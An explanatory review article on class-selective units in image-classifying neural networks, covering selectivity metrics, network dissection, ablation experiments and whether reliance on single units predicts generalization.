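# Class-selective units in image classifiers and their importance for generalization

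## What is a class-selective unit, and why was it expected to matter?

A class-selective unit is a part of an image classifier that responds much more strongly, on average, to images of one class than to images of the others. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bedroom", "waterfall" or "tow truck". Most of the classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which consist of many small computing elements (units) arranged in successive layers and which learn from labelled examples. After training, some units respond to beds, dogs or wheels. These units are easy to describe in words, and people have often used them to explain how the network recognizes things. Experiments since 2018 have tested whether the network needs them to classify new images correctly, and the results appear at first to conflict.

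### From an image to a class score

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer contains a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. To apply a filter to one patch of the image, the network multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies a non-linear function to the sum. In the networks discussed here, this is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network then moves the filter over by a step and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The results form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter's weights.

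The second layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps from the first, so its units can respond to combinations of edges and colours, and later layers combine these in turn. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examined a version of AlexNet, an early and much-studied network, with 96 maps of 55 by 55 values in its first convolutional layer. The fifth layer has 256 maps of 13 by 13, which pooling reduces to 6 by 6.

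The last convolutional layer is followed by fully connected layers, where each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below and produces a single number. The final layer has one neuron per class. The softmax function turns their outputs into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to raise the probability of the correct class on the training images. The labels give the correct class for each image but don't specify what a hidden unit, one between the input and the output layer, should respond to.

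Here, "unit" means one neuron in a fully connected layer and one whole feature map in a convolutional layer. A feature map counts as one unit because the same filter produces all its values. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer therefore has 256 units, whereas counting each position separately would give 43,264.

Generalization is accuracy on images that the network did not see in training. It has to be measured separately from training accuracy because a network can memorize its training set. The same architectures that generalize well when trained on correctly labelled images can also fit a training set with random labels, and nothing they learn that way helps them classify new images. Experimenters therefore hold back some labelled images for testing. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this for the two large datasets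 that recur in this field. They held back 50 images per class for ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, and 200 per class for Places, which has 365 scene classes.

### Removing a unit

The most direct way to test whether a trained network relies on a unit is to remove it, which is called ablation. The experimenter records the network's accuracy on held-out images, then fixes the unit's output at a constant for every image, leaves the other weights unchanged, and records the accuracy again. The drop in accuracy measures the unit's importance.

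The constant is usually zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared zero with the unit's own average activation in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The average did more damage, although it might be expected to do less because it keeps the input to later layers closer to normal. They used zero from then on. Zhou, Sun and colleagues set the unit's weights and bias to zero, which has the same effect because the unit then contributes nothing for any image.

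In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out that work on network compression has shown that a network can lose many units and recover its overall accuracy with further training. They therefore did not retrain the network after removing units, so their ablations measure how much the existing network depends on those units rather than how well it could perform after retraining.

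Redundancy is harder to deal with. If two units carry the same information, removing either one alone may barely reduce accuracy, even though the network needs at least one of them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make this one of their main criticisms of single-unit ablation in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Cumulative ablation partly addresses the problem. The experimenter removes more and more units in a stated order and records the accuracy at each step, which gives a curve instead of a single number.

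### The class selectivity index

Testing whether selective units matter more than others requires a numerical measure of selectivity. Most studies use the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, which is calculated separately for each unit.

1. Show the network one image and average the unit's feature map over all its positions, after the non-linearity. A map with the four values 0, 2, 10 and 8 gives 5. (A neuron in a fully connected layer already gives one number, so there is nothing to average.)
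2. Do this for every image in the test set, and average the results within each class. This yields one mean response per class.
3. Take the highest class mean, $\mu_{max}$, and the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$, and divide their difference by their sum:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Suppose there are three classes, and a unit's mean response is 6 to bedrooms, 2 to kitchens and 1 to streets. The two lower means average 1.5, so the index is (6 − 1.5) / (6 + 1.5), or 0.6. A unit with the same mean for all three classes would score 0, and one that responded only to bedrooms would score 1. The index cannot fall outside this range because the ReLU prevents negative responses.

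The index depends only on the ratio of the two means. If the response to the top class is *r* times the average response to the rest, the index equals (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1). A ratio of 2 gives an index of one third, a ratio of 4 gives 0.6, as in the example, and a ratio of 9 gives 0.8. The scale is compressed at its upper end, so raising the index from 0.8 to 0.9 requires increasing the ratio from 9 to 19.

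Leavitt and Morcos add 10⁻⁷ to the index's denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a unit never responds to any input. Such a dead unit scores 0. They also exclude the output layer, because its units must be class-selective for the network to classify. In their 2018 ablation paper, Zhou and colleagues compute the index for every class, not only the top one. In the example, this gives 0.6 for bedrooms, about −0.27 for kitchens and −0.6 for streets. The largest of these values is the ordinary index.

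Class selectivity is narrower than what people often mean by selectivity. Feature selectivity is a preference for some visual property, such as an edge at a certain angle, a texture or an object part, which may or may not coincide with a class. In a network that classifies scenes, a unit that responds to lamps will be active for bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms, but the index treats only one of these as the unit's class and groups the others with the remaining classes. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure feature selectivity and that their index is an imperfect measure of how much information a unit carries, since a unit with a little information about every class would score low. Later critics developed this second objection much further.

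### The precedent in neuroscience

The form of the index, a difference over a sum, comes from systems neuroscience, where it describes the tuning of single nerve cells. *Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System* (2018), for instance, takes each cell's response to stripes at its best orientation, subtracts its response to stripes at right angles to those, and divides by the sum of the two responses. Researchers who study the face-responsive regions of the macaque brain use the same form to compare responses to faces and to other objects. In *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, Bao and Tsao (2018) recorded from one such region and found that 90% of the cells had a face index above 0.33, meaning that they responded at least about twice as strongly to faces as to other objects. They then studied those cells. *Convolutional neural networks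 explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* (2020) applies the face index to artificial networks, using a cut-off of one third to pick out face-selective units.

The indices make different comparisons, though. The face index compares responses to two categories chosen in advance, faces and other objects. The orientation index compares a cell's response to the orientation that drew its largest response with its response to stripes at right angles to that one. The class index likewise uses the largest response, here to a class, but compares it with the average over all the other classes (999 in ImageNet).

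The formula came with a way of thinking, which Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, trace to the study of receptive fields, the stimuli that make a given cell respond. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges in a particular place. Much later, researchers found "concept cells", which respond to an individual object more or less regardless of how it looks in the picture. The standard account of vision was built on findings like these, with cells at early stages responding to simple patterns and cells at the final stages responding to objects. Convolutional networks seemed to follow the same sequence, with units responding to edges in the first layers, textures in the middle and object-like patterns near the output.

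It is hard to say how much of this emphasis reflected the brain and how much reflected the equipment. Barrett and colleagues attribute part of it to technical limits on recording. They cite a number of studies in which clearly tuned cells were fairly uncommon and cells with ambiguous tuning carried a good deal of information, especially when analysed as a population. The precedent that made selective units look important was therefore already in some doubt by 2018. The assumption that a cell has one fixed tuning has since been questioned too. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that face cells in macaques change what they encode about a face roughly a tenth of a second after it appears.

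### Object detectors that nobody asked for

Findings from a group at MIT did the most to draw attention to single units in image classifiers. In the 2014 paper, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained AlexNet on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut out the regions responsible, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. The workers described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. For around 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme.

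In the early layers, the themes were mostly colours and simple elements. In the last pooled convolutional layer, many were objects, with 15 units detecting buildings, 9 detecting people and 6 each detecting a different type of lamp. The network was trained with labels for scenes, not objects. Of the layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects.

Zhou and colleagues also had some evidence that these objects were useful for classification. They deleted objects from correctly classified pictures one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the correct score, until the network's classification changed. For bedrooms, the bed was still in the minimal picture in 87% of cases. The number of units that emerged for each kind of object also correlated more strongly with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it occurs in the images (0.54). This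 is suggestive, but they deleted objects from the pictures rather than units from the network, so the deletions show that the bed matters to the classification, not that any particular bed unit does.

Asking people to label every unit is slow, and it leaves the label to their judgement. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the step. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand visual concepts (objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours), most of them marked pixel by pixel. Their method gives a unit its label in this way:

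1. Run all the Broden images through the network and find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the concept annotation, and mark every region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked region and the concept share by the area that the two cover together, summed over the dataset. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
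4. If the best ratio is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

If a unit's marked regions covered 100 pixels, the regions labelled "bed" covered 200 and the two shared 60, the ratio would be 60/240, or 0.25. A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient by comparison, presumably in part because the marked regions are so small by construction that they cannot cover much of a large object. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable.

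Human raters also checked the labels. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans. The automatic labels did worse in the first layer, where raters accepted 37% of them and 82% of the human ones, mainly because Broden has few words for what those units respond to. The method can only assign labels that the dataset contains, and its choice is sometimes odd. For example, it labelled a unit as detecting a chequered texture when human annotators saw a window detector.

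In perhaps the clearest example, Bau and colleagues used a later version of the method to find a unit that responds to airplanes in a 16-layer network trained on 365 scene classes. The training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". Thresholding the peak activation of this one unit separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from all its other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

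### The dispute of 2018

A unit could respond reliably to airplanes and still make no difference to the network's answer, if later layers give it little weight or get the same information from other units. According to Morcos and colleagues, no earlier study of selective units had tested whether the network's output depended on those units in particular. They tested this by ablating units in three networks and reported that a unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. They also suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that explaining networks through such units could mislead.

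Zhou and colleagues, a team that included three *Network Dissection* co-authors, replied within months. They confirmed that removing a single unit barely changes overall accuracy and that class selectivity does not identify the units that matter most to it. But they argued that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. When they removed a unit that responds to beds, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the network got markedly worse at recognizing bedrooms and youth hostels.

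## Does the selectivity index measure what people mean by selectivity?

Both sides of the 2018 dispute scored units with the class selectivity index, which compares a unit's average response to its top class with its average response to all other classes. People who call a unit a bed detector usually mean something stronger, that it responds to nearly every picture of a bed and to hardly anything else.

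Two numbers from signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, capture this expectation. Both depend on a chosen activation threshold, above which the unit counts as "on". The hit rate is the share of the class's images that turn the unit on, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do so. A good detector has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. The index includes neither number, and a unit can score close to 1 even if most images of its class don't turn it on.

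### Testing AlexNet's units as detectors

In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) checked how far different measures of selectivity agree. They examined 233 units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, and 2,738 and 2,239 units in its two fully connected hidden layers, fc6 and fc7. For each unit, they used the responses to 721,536 images that the network had classified correctly, an average of about 720 per class. Leaving out the misclassified images probably makes the units look more selective than they are, since a unit's failure to respond to its class may contribute to an error.

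They compared these measures:

- Localist selectivity is all or nothing. A unit is localist for a class if its weakest response to any image of that class is stronger than its strongest response to any other image.
- Precision is the share of the 60 most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. The number 60 comes from the 2014 work of Zhou and colleagues, although they looked for a common theme rather than a shared class label.
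- The class selectivity index is the measure from the 2018 dispute.
- Recall at fixed precision begins with a threshold high enough that a set share of the images above it, say 95%, belong to the class. The score is the share of the class's images that exceed this threshold.
- Maximum informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, at whichever threshold makes the difference largest. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit whose response is unrelated to the class scores about 0.
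- For the human reading of generated images, a program adjusts the pixels of an image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. People then report whether they can recognize an object in it.

The measures gave very different results for the same network. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, an earlier comparison on AlexNet, the same group found no localist units, although researchers had reported some in recurrent networks, which process sequences. Precision and the class selectivity index suggested far more selectivity than the stricter measures did. In the 2020 study, the units that scored highest had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both. Gale and colleagues saw the same pattern when they extended the comparison to other networks, and concluded that convolutional image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their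 hidden layers.

The size of their image set helps to explain the disagreement. Sixty images are about 8% of an average class, so a unit could have a precision of 1 and still respond weakly, or not at all, to the other 92%. Generated images have a similar limitation because they show only what activates the unit most strongly. A person may recognize a lighthouse in such an image, but this doesn't show how many photographs of lighthouses would activate the unit.

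Maximum informedness is lenient in a different way: it can be high even when most of the images that turn a unit on come from other classes. A unit with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has an informedness of 0.89. But 1% of the images from the other 999 classes is about 7,200 images, compared with about 650 hits, so only 8% of the images that turn the unit on belong to its class. Recall at fixed precision would show this problem, which is a good reason to report both measures.

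The conclusion that there are no object detectors therefore depends on how good a detector has to be. The airplane unit of Bau and colleagues has a balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the share of other images correctly left out) of 85.6%, which corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. That is high, but if the unit's miss rate and false-alarm rate were equal, it would also turn on for 14.4% of images from the other 998 ImageNet classes, and only about one in 85 of the images that activated it would show an airplane. It would be reasonable for Bau and colleagues to call this an airplane unit and for Gale and colleagues to deny that it detects airplanes.

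### Rare responses, constant offsets and silence

Simple invented units show where the selectivity index differs from the ordinary idea of selectivity. The calculations here are illustrative and don't come from any of the papers.

Suppose a unit responds to 1% of the images in one class and to no other images. In an average class of 720 images, that is about seven. The unit's mean over the other classes is zero, so the index is μ/μ, or 1, however small its mean μ for that one class is. The index can also be high when the unit responds to other images. If it gives 100 for that rare 1% and 0.1 for every other image, the few strong responses raise its mean for the class to about 1.1, compared with 0.1 for the other classes, and the index is 0.83.

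The index also changes when a constant is added to every response. If a unit's mean response is 0.9 for its top class and 0.1 for the others, its index is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8. Adding 1 to every response raises the means to 1.9 and 1.1 and lowers the index to 0.8/3.0, or 0.27. The unit still carries the same information, because the next layer can cancel the constant by adjusting its bias.

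Leavitt and Morcos ran into this problem when they tried leaky ReLUs, which scale negative values down instead of setting them to zero. The index requires activations that are never negative, so they subtracted the minimum activation before computing it. This keeps the index between 0 and 1 but makes it depend on one extreme value. In the example, a minimum of −0.1 would give an index of 0.67, and a minimum of −1 would give 0.27. Ordinary ReLUs never output negative values, but a unit with a steady background response to every image still gets a lower index than its differences between classes would suggest.

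Now take a unit that is silent for one of ten classes and equally active for the other nine. Its highest class mean is some value *a*. The remaining nine classes include the silent one, so they average 8*a*/9, and the index is

$$\frac{a - \tfrac{8}{9}a}{a + \tfrac{8}{9}a} = \frac{1}{17} \approx 0.06$$

A unit that is silent for one class and equally active for all the others has a selectivity index of about 0.06 with 10 classes and 0.0005 with 1,000, even though its silence identifies one class without error. Maximum informedness also gives this unit a low score if only high activation counts as a detection, because with 10 classes the unit turns on for eight of the nine classes other than its top class. The score is perfect only if low activation counts as a detection.

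### Units that signal an absence

Real units do carry information in what suppresses them. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "encoded absence" for cases where the presence of a concept in an image lowers a unit's activation. To produce this effect, a network needs a negative weight from a unit that responds to the concept, and some source of positive input, such as a second concept or the bias, that keeps the suppressed unit active when the concept is missing.

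Hesse and colleagues observed this in a very small network they trained to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" acquired a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue pixels, and a negative weight from one that responded to green.

They then tested networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. Some patches were random, and others came from the image regions that activated the unit least. In VGG-19, a convolutional network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a least-activating patch. In ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03.

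Suppression was statistically significant in all 512 of the VGG-19 units, 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of the 768 in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Suppression is therefore common, but these counts don't establish that it is strong in every unit. Some drop is unsurprising because the researchers chose the patches for their low activation, though the patches did lower the response even when pasted into quite different images. Suppression was also weaker in the middle of ResNet-50. In its second block, for instance, the average was 0.45 with random patches and 0.38 with least-activating patches.

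Few of these units are likely to resemble the invented unit that is silent for one class and equally active for all others. In the examples that Hesse and colleagues show, a unit responds to features of one class and is suppressed by features of a closely related class. One ResNet-50 unit that matters for recognizing Border collies is suppressed by features of Leonbergers. This looks useful for telling similar breeds apart, but the evidence for the pattern consists of selected examples.

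The index would barely reflect the suppression. If a unit's mean response is 6 to Border collies and 2 to each of 999 other classes, its index is 0.5. If its mean response to Leonbergers falls from 2 to 0, the index rises only to 0.5004. Computing the index after the ReLU loses even more information, because the ReLU can output zero both for an image that strongly suppresses the unit and for one that merely fails to activate it.

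Hesse and colleagues also tested whether suppression affects the network's answer. For each image that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, they found the most important unit in the penultimate layer and pasted its eight least-activating patches near the border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Much of this effect probably came from the patches' own content, since a patch showing part of another animal is evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising, so that only suppression could change the answer, it changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

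### Why mutual information ranks units differently

Mutual information gives credit for any response that helps to identify the class, including silence. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the class, in bits, that comes from knowing the unit's response. For classes *c* and responses *r*, the formula is

$$I = \sum_{c,r} p(c,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,r)}{p(c)\,p(r)}$$

where *p*(*c*, *r*) is the probability that an image belongs to class *c* and produces response *r*, and *p*(*c*) and *p*(*r*) are the separate probabilities. The formula contains no average activation, so adding a constant to every response makes no difference.

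The table compares four invented units that are either off or on at a fixed level, with ten equally common classes. Identifying the class with certainty would take log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In the informedness column, only high activation counts as a detection.

| Unit | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) | Maximum informedness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On for every image of one class | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
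| On for 1% of the images of one class | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| On for every image of five classes | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Off for one class, on for the other nine | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The unit that is on for one class and the unit that is off for one class are equally informative, although their indices are at opposite ends of the scale. The most informative unit is the one that responds to five of the ten classes, because its response always rules out half of them. That unit would be hard to describe in a word unless the five classes had something in common.

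The selectivity index and mutual information can move in opposite directions in real networks too. Morcos and colleagues compared convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization, a step that rescales each unit's activations using statistics from a small batch of images. With batch normalization, units had a lower selectivity index but carried more mutual information about the class. A reader who saw only the index might conclude that batch normalization made the units worse at distinguishing classes.

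### The case for keeping the index

Leavitt and Morcos chose the index because it resembles many widely used measures, is easy to compute and is differentiable. It had to be differentiable so they could build it into a training loss, which requires a score that changes smoothly as the weights change. Precision instead stays constant while activations shift slightly, then jumps when an image of one class replaces an image of another in the top 60.

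The selectivity index resembles earlier measures, especially those from neuroscience, but the field had no single standard. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines its own class selectivity index from the labels of the images that activate a unit most, weighted by how strongly each activates it. A unit scores 1 if all these images come from a single class and 0 if each comes from a different class. Despite its name, this index is closer to precision than to the ratio of means.

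Leavitt and Morcos also point out that a unit responding to only ten cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set would have an index of 1 but a precision of 0.11 over the top 1,000 images. They found that in an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fewer than a tenth of units were silent for at least half of the images unless training very strongly encouraged selectivity. This makes the extreme case unlikely in ordinary networks. But the check counts any response above zero, so it doesn't exclude units that respond faintly to everything and very strongly to a few images.

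They also measured precision in networks trained to have a lower or higher index. Precision generally rose and fell with the index, though less consistently when they strongly encouraged selectivity in a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The index therefore reflected something beyond its own formula. But Gale and colleagues consider precision misleadingly high too, so agreement between the two measures doesn't establish that selective units have good hit rates.

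Leavitt and Morcos reject several other measures because these relate a unit's activity to the network's accuracy, which makes them unsuitable for testing whether selectivity affects accuracy. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply in general to hit and false-alarm rates, which compare the unit's response with the true label. It does apply in part to the rates Gale and colleagues calculated, because they used only images that the network had classified correctly.

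The index seems a reasonable choice for tracking average selectivity during training, but it is a poor basis for calling an individual unit a class detector.

### What the choice of measure changes in the dispute

The 2018 ablation experiments compared units with higher and lower scores on the index and found that the high-scoring units were no more important than the others. If Gale and colleagues are right, hardly any of the high-scoring units were detectors in the strict sense, so the experiments provide little evidence about how losing a true detector would affect a network. The same criticism weakens the opposing case, because the label "bed unit" may lead readers to expect a much more reliable response to beds than the unit gives.

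A different measure could also change which units count as selective, and so change the correlation between selectivity and importance. Morcos and colleagues checked this by repeating their ablation analysis with mutual information. Mutual information was also a poor predictor of the damage from removing a unit, although the results were somewhat less consistent, with some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 networks. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) used two measures, a category selectivity index and sparseness (how far a unit's activity is concentrated on a few images), and compared both with the effect of deleting each unit in AlexNet.

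Lado (2025) compared selectivity metrics more broadly, using units that respond to faces. The metrics agreed poorly with rankings based on removing units, and their agreement with each other varied with the stage of processing, the spatial scale and whether the network had been trained. Yet faces could be decoded from the units' activity with similar accuracy whichever metric was used. The choice of metric therefore matters a good deal for claims about particular units, but apparently much less for whether a group of units contains information about faces.

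None of this changes the measured damage from an ablation. Removing the bed unit reduced accuracy on bedrooms by the same amount whether or not "bed unit" is an accurate name for it. Experimenters can also remove units in random order, which requires no measure of selectivity.

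## Do networks that generalize well depend less on single units?

In the first half of their 2018 paper, Morcos and colleagues compared whole networks by removing units in random order. They found that networks that classify new images well lost accuracy more slowly than networks that don't. They later drew on this result in suggesting that selective units might be harmful.

### Why memorization might take more units

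The prediction came from an informal argument about capacity. Suppose two networks are trained on the same large dataset, and one learns regularities that connect the images to their labels while the other memorizes the label of each image. A long list of unrelated labels takes more space to store than a rule, so the memorizing network should use more of its capacity and therefore more directions (a direction is one unit's activation, or a weighted sum of several units' activations). Disturbing a randomly chosen direction is then more likely to affect one that the network uses. Morcos and colleagues call this a rough intuition and add that it assumes the memorizing network uses a non-negligible part of its capacity.

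Using more units does not by itself explain why a memorizing network would lose accuracy faster than a rule-based one when random units are removed. Suppose each network has 100 units, of which the rule-based network uses 10 and the memorizing network uses 80. Removing one unit at random has a 10% chance of hitting a useful unit in the rule-based network and an 80% chance in the memorizing one. But a hit removes a tenth of the rule-based network's useful units and only an eightieth of the memorizing network's, so the expected loss is 1% of the useful units in both. The memorizing network's accuracy should fall faster only if the networks also differ in some other way, such as the memorizing network's units duplicating each other less.

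### Networks trained on shuffled labels

To force networks to memorize, Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels of some fraction of the training images. This kept the number of images per label the same but broke any real connection between those images and their labels. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. They then removed units cumulatively, in ten random orders, from all layers of the MNIST network and from only the last three layers of the other two.

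They scored these networks on training accuracy, because no network can generalize from shuffled labels. Each curve therefore began near 100% and fell to chance. The curves fell much faster for networks trained on shuffled labels than for those trained on true labels, although a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster fall.

Removing units tests only the directions in activation space that line up with units. The researchers therefore also added random noise to every unit in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, scaled to how much each unit's activation normally varied. The networks trained on shuffled labels were again more sensitive. Because the noise disturbs all the units, this is better evidence of general fragility than of dependence on any one direction.

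Later work suggests that redundancy fills the gap in the capacity argument. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) attributes part of a network's robustness to several units representing the same feature. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022) reports that memorization reduces this kind of overlap. In a three-layer network trained on MNIST, pairs of first-layer neurons shared less mutual information when more of the training labels were shuffled.

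*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) looks at single images instead. The experimenters trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomized. For 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they removed the neurons most important to that image, one at a time, until the network's prediction changed. This took fewer than ten neurons for more than 90% of the mislabelled images, and significantly more for correctly labelled ones. If each memorized label depends on a few neurons with no backup, removing neurons at random will soon change some of those predictions. That would explain the steep curves even if no unit is important to the network as a whole.

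### Two hundred networks with the same data

A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of identical shape on unmodified CIFAR-10. The networks differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training images, and their learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights). The five that generalized best were more robust to cumulative ablation than the five that generalized worst.

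To compare all 200 networks, the researchers calculated the area under each ablation curve. Suppose a network's accuracy is 100%, 90%, 60%, 20% and 10% when none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its units are removed. The area is about 0.56. If accuracy instead falls from 100% to 50%, 20%, 10% and 10% at the same points, the area is about 0.34. Networks with larger areas tended to have lower generalization error.

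The networks fell into distinct clusters, which the researchers thought might reflect the limited set of solutions that training found. Area and error were negatively correlated within clusters too. But the researchers had varied the learning rate to obtain networks that generalized differently, and learning rate could affect both generalization and robustness to ablation without either causing the other. The experiment shows that the relationship doesn't depend on shuffled labels, but it doesn't show what causes the relationship.

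### A substitute for a test set?

The area can be computed from the training images alone, so it might replace some of the held-out images that experimenters use to decide when to stop training or which settings to use. Morcos and colleagues tested it for both purposes.

For early stopping, they followed the area during the training of an MNIST network. It began to fall at about the point where test loss and training loss separated, which is the usual sign that a network has begun to overfit. The rank correlation between area and test loss was −0.728. (The main text ties this figure to the MNIST network, whereas the caption of the plot names a CIFAR-10 convolutional network.)

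To test whether the area could help choose settings, they trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. Their pick had the highest test accuracy of the 48 in 13% of draws, and was among the top five in 83% and the top ten in 98%. Picking at random would give about 2%, 10% and 21%. On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was 1 percentage point below the best available.

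This result is useful for picking a good setting, though perhaps not the best one. Undertraining may explain some of the correlation. A poor learning rate can leave a network undertrained, and such a network would start its ablation curve lower and also do worse on new images. The researchers described these as proof-of-principle experiments on simple datasets.

### Dropout protects up to a point

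Dropout is a training method that sets a random fraction of units to zero at each step. Because this resembles ablation, dropout should reduce a network's reliance on single units, but Morcos and colleagues argued that it does so only up to the fraction used in training. A memorizing network with enough capacity can withstand dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others, but training encourages only as many copies as that fraction requires. An experimenter who removes a larger fraction starts to remove every copy of some information.

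In one test, fully connected networks were trained on MNIST with either true or shuffled labels, at dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. All the networks lost little training accuracy until the share of units removed reached the dropout fraction. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much sooner in the networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout fractions, so their robustness must have come mostly from something other than the amount of dropout. Dropout did make memorization harder, since networks trained on shuffled labels took longer to converge and reached worse solutions at higher dropout fractions.

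### What batch normalization changes

Batch normalization had a broader effect, making CIFAR-10 networks consistently and substantially more robust to cumulative ablation. Morcos and colleagues trained four networks with it and four without. Without batch normalization, many feature maps were highly selective, and some were dead. With it, selectivity was lower and mutual information was higher, which suggests that the maps carried information about several classes instead of one.

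Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, propose how batch normalization reduces reliance on single units. Batch normalization rescales each unit's activation using its average and standard deviation over the batch. An image is grouped with different images each time it appears, so these statistics vary, and so does the image's normalized activation. Averaged over training, this noise acts approximately like a penalty on the scale of each unit's output. The part of the penalty that comes from the batch average is larger for units with larger outputs, which pushes units towards equal magnitude and discourages reliance on any one of them. The penalty is inversely proportional to the batch size. They derived this for a single layer, assuming that its neurons were independent, and then found similar behaviour in convolutional networks.

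The same analysis shows why batch normalization is a poor test of whether selectivity affects generalization. According to Luo and colleagues, batch normalization also allows higher learning rates, reduces correlations between neurons and limits the size of the weights. Any of these could improve generalization, so a network with batch normalization may generalize better and have less selective units without the lower selectivity causing the improvement.

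### How the predictor fared in later tests

Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, most directly tested whether networks that generalize well depend less on single units. They trained 96 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, varying the batch size, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the optimization algorithm. They removed random units from the last three convolutional layers and found a correlation of −0.61 between the area under the ablation curve and generalization error. Networks that withstood ablation better therefore tended to generalize better, but a linear fit would account for only about 37% of the variation in error.

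Their own measure did better, at −0.82. They replaced a layer's activations with an approximation built from a few non-negative patterns, instead of removing units, and recorded accuracy as they allowed more patterns. Networks that needed few patterns to classify images of a single class tended to generalize well.

Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a close relative of the idea by removing individual weights rather than units. Their starting point gives the capacity argument a more formal version. Let α be the largest share of weights that one can remove at random without raising the training loss by more than a set tolerance. With probability 1 − δ, the average gap between training and test error in the pruned networks is at most

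$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\log\frac{m}{\delta}+\log c}{2(m-1)}}$$

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, *m* the number of training images and *c* the number of values of α tried. The more weights one can remove, the smaller the bound. For many large networks the bound is too loose to constrain anything, so Kuhn and colleagues treated it as motivation and relied on experiments.

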